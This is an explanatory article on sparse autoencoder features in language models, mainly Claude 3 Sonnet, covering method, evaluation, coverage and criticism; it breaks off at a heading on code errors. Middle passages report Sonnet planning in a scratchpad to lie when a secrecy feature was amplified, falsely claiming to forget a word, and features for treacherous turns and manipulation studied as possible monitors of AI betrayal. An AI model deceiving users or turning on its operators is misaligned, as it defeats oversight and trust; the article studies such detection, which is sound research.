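# Sparse autoencoder features for code bugs, sycophancy, refusal and unsafe instructions in language models

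## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and how one is found and tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a *feature*. Many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a bridge in San Francisco, a bug in a program, a gushing compliment or a request for help with a crime. Researchers watch which features are active while a model works, and they change a feature's strength to see whether the model's output changes.

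Researchers know exactly what arithmetic each unit of a trained network performs, but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. This old difficulty, which the method is meant to address, makes faults hard to diagnose and safety hard to certify. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 introduction from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the researchers' position to that of neuroscientists studying the brain.

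Much of the interest in features for bugs, flattery and dangerous requests goes back to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024 and posted to arXiv in May 2026. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They wrote that many of the features they found seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that they had not shown any to be actually useful.

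### Directions in the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers, known as the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds its output back to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to look for what the model is representing.

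An older plan was to study neurons, the simple units inside each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Researchers could simply name every neuron if each stood for one concept, but early attempts went badly. The most famous counterexample was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

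Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats superposition as one explanation of polysemanticity and describes three other ways a neuron could mix concepts.

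A space of D dimensions can hold only D directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are almost at right angles. Because any one passage of text involves only a few concepts, the directions for different concepts can overlap slightly and rarely interfere with one another. On this view, a concept is a direction, its strength at a token is how far the residual stream points in that direction, and a neuron responds to a mix of concepts because it overlaps with many of their directions.

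Templeton and colleagues checked whether their features duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, describe 100 random features and 100 random neurons and predict the activity of each on new text. On average, the features were significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

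Several groups have since argued again for analyzing models through their neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as SAE features are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

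Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. When judged by their output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

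This weakens the argument that researchers need a second network to interpret the first, though it doesn't make the features in Claude 3 Sonnet less real. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved from its long-term programme of decomposing whole models into interpretable parts to research likely to affect safety work within about 18 months.

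### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder converts an activation vector into feature strengths, and the decoder converts those strengths back into an approximation of the vector. Templeton and colleagues first rescaled Sonnet's activations so that their average squared length equalled D, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Write **x** for one rescaled vector and F for the number of features in the dictionary. The encoder computes the activation of feature *i* as

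$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a learned vector of D weights, $b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a learned number called a bias, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_1^{\mathrm{dec}} + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_2^{\mathrm{dec}} + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_F^{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

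where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the rebuilt vector, $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a learned bias vector, and $\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the vector that feature *i* contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left( \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_2 \right)$$

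The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations, and double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an L1 penalty on feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Templeton and colleagues used 5. The penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match. The *feature direction*, written $\mathbf{d}_i$ below, is $\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ rescaled to length 1. The feature's strength is $f_i$ times the original length of $\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$.

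*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the common TopK design, which enforces sparsity by keeping only the K largest activations at each token instead of using a penalty.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It does not measure whether those features are meaningful, but researchers hope they will turn out to be concepts. Templeton and colleagues list among their limitations that they had no objective that measured interpretability itself and no principled way to decide how much accuracy to trade for sparsity.

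### A worked example

In a simple example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features, labelled "code error", "flattery" and "refusal". All three decoder vectors have length 1. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so these overlap, as features do in superposition. The encoder uses the same vectors as its weights, with a bias of −0.5 for each feature, and the decoder's bias is zero. At one token, the model's activation vector is **x** = (2, 0.3).

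| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum before ReLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | (1, 0) | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Flattery | (0, 1) | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| Refusal | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 − 0.24 − 0.5 = −1.94 | 0 |

Only the code error feature is active. The decoder rebuilds the vector as 1.5 × (1, 0) = (1.5, 0), which leaves an error of (0.5, 0.3). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the loss for this token is 0.34 + 0.15 = 0.49.

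The negative bias has removed a weak flattery signal, which may have been noise. It has also reduced the code error feature's activation by a quarter, from 2 units, the vector's actual length in that direction, to 1.5. Real SAEs with an L1 penalty underestimate activations in a similar way. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms the method.

*Clamping* means fixing a feature's strength at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error left over, changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction, added the old error back, and let the model's later layers run on the result. Suppose that the refusal feature's highest activation on the training data was 2, and a researcher clamps it to twice that maximum, which is 4. The new reconstruction is

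(1.5, 0) + 4 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−0.9, −3.2)

and adding back the error of (0.5, 0.3) gives (−0.4, −2.9). The later layers now receive this vector in place of (2, 0.3). In general, clamping feature *i* from strength $f_i$ to strength *c* changes the vector to

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

so it amounts to a push along one direction. A clamp to zero removes the feature, which researchers call ablation. The encoder never produces a negative activation, but a researcher can still clamp to a negative value and push the vector the opposite way. Clamping the code error feature to −3, for example, turns (2, 0.3) into (−2.5, 0.3).

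Turning refusal up in this example also unintentionally turns the code error feature off. When the new vector (−0.4, −2.9) goes back through the encoder, that feature's activation is zero, because −0.4 − 0.5 is below zero. In a model with many dimensions, two directions usually overlap far less, but a very large push along one can still affect other features.

With Sonnet, the authors clamped each feature at every token, typically to values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. They usually saw interesting effects only outside the feature's natural range. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires along with several related ones, while a clamp changes only that feature. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token indefinitely.

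### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the final fine-tuned version of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layers and so takes less compute to work with, and partly because it sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which helps when a feature is spread across several layers. They chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there.

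The three dictionaries held 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which in the largest is fewer than one in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, stayed in the error term, which a search through the dictionary does not cover.

The authors called a feature dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that measure, 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million live features out of 34 million. The authors expected better training to reduce the share of dead features. The measure may overstate that share a little, because a feature for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead.

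The SAEs' training text resembled parts of Sonnet's pretraining data. It included no images and none of the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes its models. The passages used to work out what each feature responds to came from two public collections of text, The Pile and Common Crawl, and also included no such dialogue. A label like "sycophantic praise" therefore describes what a feature responds to in text such as film subtitles and forum posts, and the feature may not respond the same way when Claude answers a user.

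### Finding one feature among millions

Nobody can read through 34 million features, so the main method in "Scaling Monosemanticity" was to write a prompt about a concept and list the features that fired most strongly on a particular token. For the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were a feature for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Only the first is what most people would mean by the Golden Gate Bridge feature, even though this is an easy case.

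The strongest features on a prompt often track punctuation, grammar or an incidental word. To filter these out, the authors used sets of prompts. They kept features that fired on every positive example and discarded any that also fired on negative examples, which resembled the positive ones but lacked the concept. Sometimes a Claude model wrote the examples. To find a feature for insecure code, they trained a linear classifier on feature activity over a small set of secure and vulnerable programs, and looked for the features that best separated the two.

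After finding one good feature, it may be worth examining its neighbours. The authors ranked features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, and farther away they found features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite. They also saw *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

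All of these methods find features that are *active*. A feature can be very active and have little to do with what the model writes next. *Attribution* estimates how much a feature contributed to a given output. The researcher picks the next token of interest, *a*, and a baseline token, *b*, and computes the gradient of the difference between their logits with respect to the residual stream. The gradient is a vector that gives the effect on that difference of a small change in each dimension. The attribution of feature *i* is then

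$$A_i = f_i \left( \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} (\ell_a - \ell_b) \right)$$

where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the two logits and $f_i$ is the feature's strength. In the worked example, if the gradient were (0.4, −0.1), the code error feature would have an attribution of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Turning it off should then lower the model's preference for *a* over *b* by about 0.6. The estimate treats the rest of the network as if it were linear, which it is not, so the authors used it to draw up a shortlist and then ablated the features on it to measure the real effect.

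Attribution can predict the effect of ablating a feature much better than activity does. Researchers asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared the answer "Sacramento" with "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like the steps of the inference. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th. Across this prompt and one other, attribution correlated with the measured effect of ablation at about 0.81, compared with 0.12 for activity. Two prompts are a small sample, and the researchers called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked.

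Automatic labels made every one of these searches quicker. Peng and colleagues describe the basic recipe. A language model receives some texts on which a feature fires strongly and others on which it fires weakly or not at all, and writes down what the first group has in common. To score the label, a model marks a further batch of texts for the presence of that concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's real activity. (Model diffing, a later way of finding features, compares their activity in two versions of one model.)

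A convincing label is weak evidence by itself. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that SAEs, probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using the standard statistics of the day found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

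### Five questions to ask of a feature

A feature with a promising label still has to pass some tests before anyone should rely on it. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Is it specific? When the feature fires, how often is the labelled concept present?
2. Is it sensitive? When the concept is present, how often does the feature fire?
3. Does clamping it change the model's behaviour as the label would lead one to expect?
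4. Does it work on kinds of data that played no part in finding it?
5. Does it beat a simpler method?

Specificity and sensitivity, used in this way, are what statisticians call precision and recall, and a feature can do well on one and poorly on the other. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 flattering passages, and a "flattery" feature fires on 100 passages, 90 of which are flattering. Its specificity is 90%, but its sensitivity is only 9%. The feature would look excellent to someone who checked only the passages where it fires, but if used to detect flattery it would miss 910 of the 1,000 flattering passages.

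Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features with straightforward meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations of each, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match with the label. Nearly all strong activations matched. Weak ones matched less well; the bridge feature, for example, also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers chose these four because they were easy to grade, and did not present them as typical. For most of the safety-related features, they printed ungraded passages from the 20 inputs that activated each feature most strongly, and any feature looks most specific on such passages.

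The researchers said they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale, because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept, especially an abstract one. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it will not activate on much of the text that the label seems to cover. The researchers did one basic check, running the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation every time. That is a good result for a famous object with a distinctive name, but it is little evidence that features for flattery or deceit are sensitive. Later researchers have measured failures of sensitivity, including *feature absorption*, in which a general feature does not activate on cases where a more specific feature activates instead.

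There is much more evidence on clamping. With the bridge feature clamped at 10 times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the transit feature at 5 times its maximum, it mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. These are fair tests of the labels, because the authors wrote the labels from text that activates a feature and then clamped it in prompts where it was inactive. But they mostly showed striking results on single prompts and gave no success rates over larger sets. They also used strengths that the features seldom or never reach in normal use. These experiments show what a push in a feature's direction *can* do to the model. Measuring how much the feature contributes to ordinary answers requires ablation at natural strength, or attribution.

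Features learned from text alone also fired on matching images, and the feature for security vulnerabilities fired on both vulnerable code and general discussion of vulnerabilities. The authors were optimistic about these results but called them very preliminary. They had chosen the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. A proper out-of-distribution test would fix the feature and a firing threshold in advance, then count hits and false alarms on a different kind of data. The paper reports no such count for any safety-related feature.

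The most important simpler method is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's activations. It learns one direction and a threshold, and needs no dictionary. Templeton and colleagues compared seven of their features with a basic version of this method. They took the average activation on one or two positive examples, subtracted the average on the negative ones, and steered the model with the difference. In two cases, gender bias and agreement, this worked about as well as the feature. In the other five, which included sycophancy, code errors and secrecy, only the feature steered the model usefully. They tuned the steering strengths by hand and judged the results by eye. They also chose the seven from cases where the feature had already worked, which biases the comparison towards the features. They conceded that with more examples the simpler method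 might do as well or better.

Later comparisons, which used more data, have mostly been unfavourable to SAEs. Peng and colleagues summarise two large evaluations on Google's open Gemma models, in which simple classifiers detected a named concept at least as well as SAEs, and plain prompting was better at steering towards one. Neurons are now another alternative to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons picked without labelled data generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

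Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful because they can find concepts nobody thought to specify, whereas these comparisons start from a concept somebody has already named. The argument seems right, if limited, and it means that the last of the five questions matters more for some jobs than for others. A company that wants to detect requests about nerve agents can collect examples and train a probe, and a feature has to beat that probe to be worth using. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong with a model has no examples with which to train one.

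## The range of concepts that features have been found to track

An auditor searching a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can find only the concepts that have features in it. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries include features for famous people, London boroughs, Python syntax, grief and coups. Templeton and colleagues label each feature with its dictionary's size and its number in that dictionary, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353, is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of 34 million features. The table lists a sample of features.

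| Kind of concept | Feature | What it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 4M/1834043, Rosalind Franklin | Her X-ray work on DNA, the Nobel Prize she did not receive |
| Place | 34M/31164353, Golden Gate Bridge | The bridge and, more weakly, similar landmarks |
| Country | 34M/32188099, Iceland | The name, and descriptions of the country |
| Field of study | 34M/9493533, brain sciences | Neuroscience books and courses, psychology, related philosophy |
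| Emotion | 1M/781220, sadness | Crying, grief, distress |
| Function in code | 1M/697189, addition | Names of functions that add numbers |
| Bias | 34M/24442848, gender-bias awareness | Discussion of which jobs are mostly held by women or men |
| Secrecy | 1M/268551, secrecy or discreetness | Black operations, pseudonymous gifts |
| Internal conflict | 1M/284095, conflicts and dilemmas | People in a quandary |
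| Power-seeking | 34M/24580545, biding time | People who hide their strength until they can strike |

Many of these features track a subject rather than a word. The California feature fires most strongly on the text after the word "California". Features for related subjects also tend to have similar directions. The features around an immunology feature, 1M/533737, include a cluster for weakened immune systems, others for particular diseases and for vaccines, and, well apart from these, a cluster for legal and social immunity.

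Other, much more mundane features activate on a particular position in a list, whatever the item is. They don't activate on the first line of a series of lists, probably because the model doesn't yet have enough context to detect the lists.

Features for mental states can take part in simple inferences. "Scaling Monosemanticity" gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how much each feature affected the choice between "sad" and "happy" as the next word. The two features with the largest effect were one for wanting time to oneself, which fired from the word "alone" onwards, and one for sadness, which fired on "John feels". The prompt does not mention sadness, so the model had apparently begun to infer it by the middle layer.

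### A feature for addition

The evidence for the addition feature is unusually good, partly because correctness in code can be stated exactly. The feature fires on a function's name, such as "bar", when the program defines that function to add two numbers, but not when it defines it to multiply them.

A simple detector of plus signs might pass that test, so another test used function composition. Two programs each had a function "foo" that adds and a function "goo" that multiplies. In the first program, "bar" calls "foo", and in the second it calls "goo". The feature fired on "bar" only in the first program. Since both programs contain a plus sign, the feature must depend on what "bar" does when it runs.

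When asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, Sonnet normally answered 2. With the addition feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. The feature was also among the ten with the highest attribution when Sonnet worked through a program that did add, with no clamping. Few features in the catalogue have this kind of evidence from an ordinary run.

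### Bias, secrecy and power-seeking

Labels for social concepts are harder to check. The gender-bias feature fires on text such as a remark that female nurses greatly outnumber male ones. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, Sonnet normally offered a mixture of "she" and "he". With the feature clamped at 5 times its maximum, it wrote that "she" was the typical choice, then discussed how stereotypes shape language. The output was more stereotyped but also discussed stereotypes more, so the label "awareness" fits the feature better than "bias".

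Templeton and colleagues also found features for slurs and hatred. When they clamped one of these at 20 times its maximum activation, Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for writing it. They found this unnerving, but pointed out that it does not mean the model would write such things in normal operation.

Turning up the secrecy feature made Sonnet plan to lie to the user. It wrote the plan in a scratchpad, where the model reasons before answering. The power-seeking group includes features for self-improving AI (34M/18151534), influence and manipulation (34M/21750411) and treacherous turns (34M/29589962). In writing about AI risk, a treacherous turn happens when a system that has behaved well while weak turns on the people who trusted it.

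The passages that activate these features most strongly are more ordinary than the labels suggest. The treacherous-turn feature fires on a prosecutor who goes back on a deal after a confession, and on online platforms that introduce advertisements once they dominate a market. The manipulation feature fires on advice about regaining a boss's favor. Novels, film subtitles and business news contain plenty of betrayal, so it's unsurprising that Sonnet, trained on such text, represents it. "Scaling Monosemanticity" distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

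Features that fire in conversation also need to be interpreted with caution. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", and discarded the features that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining ones included features for ghosts and souls, for insincere replies of "I'm fine", and for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. This might mean that Sonnet has a sinister self-image, or only that it uses the concept of dangerous AI when explaining that it is trained to be harmless.

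### The word that Sonnet could not forget

In their main attempt to use features against deception, researchers first gave Sonnet a word and then asked the model to forget it. Sonnet claimed to have done so, but a transformer cannot forget a word that is still in the conversation, because it reads the conversation as it writes each new token.

Feature 1M/284095, which represents internal conflicts and dilemmas, was active just before the final answer. When it was clamped at twice its maximum activation from that point, Sonnet's answer included the word and an explanation that the model could not forget information. Clamping 1M/560566, which represents openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer.

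Honesty is roughly the concept anyone would have tried first. The conflict result is more interesting because few people would have thought to collect examples of dilemmas to study a false claim about memory. Templeton and colleagues cite the conflict result as an advantage of dictionaries over probes.

The experiment used only one prompt, chosen because it reliably produced an untruthful answer. A feature that fires on dilemmas in films would be a poor lie detector by itself, because it would also fire on honest discussions of hard choices, and a model could presumably say something false without any sign of conflict. The experiment also doesn't show why the clamp worked. A strong push along an unrelated direction might also have changed Sonnet's usual answer, and a fair test would compare the two interventions over many prompts.

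### Languages, images and abstract discussion

The Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. The researchers had removed any English text in parentheses, so the feature could not have been responding to the English name.

Features transferred less consistently across programming languages. Those for Python syntax transferred to some extent to Java, which resembles Python, but not to Haskell, which is much less similar. The authors expected more abstract features to span more languages, but had found only one example, the feature for code errors.

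Features also responded to images, which was more surprising because the SAEs had trained only on text. Sonnet accepts images and converts them into vectors in the same residual stream as text. If it uses the same direction for the Golden Gate Bridge whether the bridge appears in text or in an image, an SAE that learned the direction from text will also detect it in a photograph. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how Sonnet represents concepts.

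A photograph also activates many features that have nothing to do with its content. These were filtered out by discarding every feature that fired on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. For a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest remaining feature was the bridge feature, followed by two for places and telephone numbers in San Francisco, then one for landmarks and nature trails. The ranking is sensible, but it depended on a well-chosen comparison picture.

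Some features also fire both on a thing and on discussion of it, as the one for security vulnerabilities does. Templeton and colleagues hoped this could help with safety. Nobody has a large collection of real cases of AI systems betraying their operators, but people have written a great deal about such betrayal. If a feature learned from that writing also fires on real betrayal, researchers could detect a kind that has never happened before. A few encouraging examples cannot show that this would work, since the feature would have to fire reliably on cases unlike any its discoverers had seen.

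### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary, researchers could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary evidently doesn't cover everything the model has learned.

To find out what decides whether a concept gets a feature, they took between 100 and 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name they did the following:

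1. They ran a short phrase ending in the name through Sonnet and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token.
2. Sonnet wrote a label for each of the five.
3. A person judged whether any label picked out that particular concept.

They then counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Common names nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was close to

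$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of features in the dictionary that are not dead. The measured frequency was consistently a little lower than this. The smallest dictionary had about 1 million live features, so a concept needed to appear roughly once in a million tokens. The middle one had about 2.7 million and the largest about 12 million, and the threshold fell accordingly. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

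The count has some flaws. For example, a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. And because the SAEs' training text closely resembled Sonnet's, it was unclear whether a concept must be common in Sonnet's training data or only in the SAEs' to get a feature.

The reconstruction can contain information about a concept even when no single feature represents it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Someone searching for a single New York City feature would not find one, and might wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept. This is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may be an obscure chemical that rarely appears in ordinary text.

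Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, though they had no estimate of the total. Finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

### Dictionaries for other models

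In June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The dictionary used the TopK design. Both companies' largest dictionaries were for commercial models whose weights outsiders could not download, which limited what other groups could check.

Most independent work has therefore used smaller dictionaries for open-weight models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the main releases. Gemma Scope, the first large public suite, covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope did the same for Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope followed. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Alibaba, adds a suite for three Qwen3 chat models, with the code and weights to be released later. The suite covers every layer of the two smaller models but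 only the first nine layers of the largest.

Their SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold. Activations below the threshold are set to zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The sparsity penalty depends only on how many features are active, not on how strong they are, so it doesn't shrink the activations of active features.

The smallest model's dictionaries hold about 16,000 or 65,000 features each, so even the larger size has about one five-hundredth as many as Sonnet's largest. If the coverage rule carried over, a dictionary of 65,000 would have separate features only for concepts that appear at least about once in 65,000 tokens. But a larger dictionary is not always better. On the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, He and colleagues found that the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less stably than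 the smaller one, and they suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

The training text also matters. He et al. trained on educational web pages, although the models they studied are built for chat. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that, of the datasets the company tried for Llama-3-8B, a large set of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat. Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries, which were also trained without chat data, may therefore lack features that matter mainly when a model is talking to a user.

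### How typical the published examples are

On the day the Sonnet paper appeared, Stephen Casper objected in *EIS XIII* (2024) that the paper consisted of illustrative examples and "cherry-picked proofs of concept". Casper had published ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier. By Casper's count, the paper fulfilled three, including a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. It did not find and remove a harmful behaviour in a way that competed with other methods.

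Casper objected that the authors first found a feature and then showed something striking it could do, but did not think research on SAEs was misguided. In a reply to a commenter, Casper proposed choosing a list of changes to the model in advance, using SAE features to make them, and comparing the results with fine-tuning and other established methods. Casper also suspected that the research might do more for Anthropic's reputation for safety than for safety itself.

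Some readers thought this criticism was too harsh. One pointed out that independent researchers could run many of the missing comparisons themselves, but could not test whether the method scaled to a model like Sonnet. That seems a fair defence of the paper as a study of scaling, but it does not support the claim that the features are relevant to safety.

Another commenter looked through passages that activated a feature labelled as AI that threatens humanity. Some of the weakest activations were on text plainly about that subject, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all other technology. The commenter admitted to hand-picking the example. But if such cases are common, a monitor could not safely ignore weak activations and would have to accept the false alarms they bring.

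The random samples in the Sonnet paper answer part of Casper's objection. Claude 3 Opus described and predicted 100 randomly chosen features more easily than 100 neurons. The researchers came to the same view after reading through 50 random features and 50 random neurons themselves. When they compared a random set of features with the neuron that best matched each one, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning, which agrees with the finding that 82% of sampled features had no neuron correlated above 0.3.

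So interpretable features are not rare, at least compared with neurons. But the samples cannot show that a typical feature steers the model as neatly as the addition feature does, or that a typical safety-related label is accurate. Casper's questions were closer to these two issues.

### Neurons reconsidered

The comparison with neurons also depends on how poorly the neurons scored for interpretability, and in 2026 several researchers argued that earlier methods had underrated them. Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable even by its most generous measure. By contrast, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

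According to Cammarata, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated inputs grow outwards from one idea. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata offers the 90% figure as a rough guide, and it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single function.

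Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions of neurons in a related Qwen model more formally. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easier than distinguishing them from passages on a similar subject. They also found some neurons that really are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that few neurons mixed unrelated concepts when judged by their output. In the Sonnet comparison, Templeton and colleagues instead had Opus describe neurons from the text on which they fire, a method by which the "John" neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. Judging neurons by their output might have narrowed the gap between features and neurons, though nobody has rerun the comparison on Sonnet that way.

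The new view also has critics. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Even if every neuron a model needs has a clear meaning, there are so many that an investigator still needs some way to decide which to read. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their model's specialised sub-networks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell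 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed at each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

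## Features for code errors, insecure code and backdoors

Templeton and colleagues describe three more code features in Claude 3 Sonnet that are relevant to safety: one for errors (1M/1013764), one for insecure code (1M/570621) and one for backdoors (34M/1385669), which are hidden ways into a system. They tested the error feature much more thoroughly than the other two. Its label, like that of the addition feature, is fairly easy to check, because anyone can run a program and see whether it fails.

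### The code error feature

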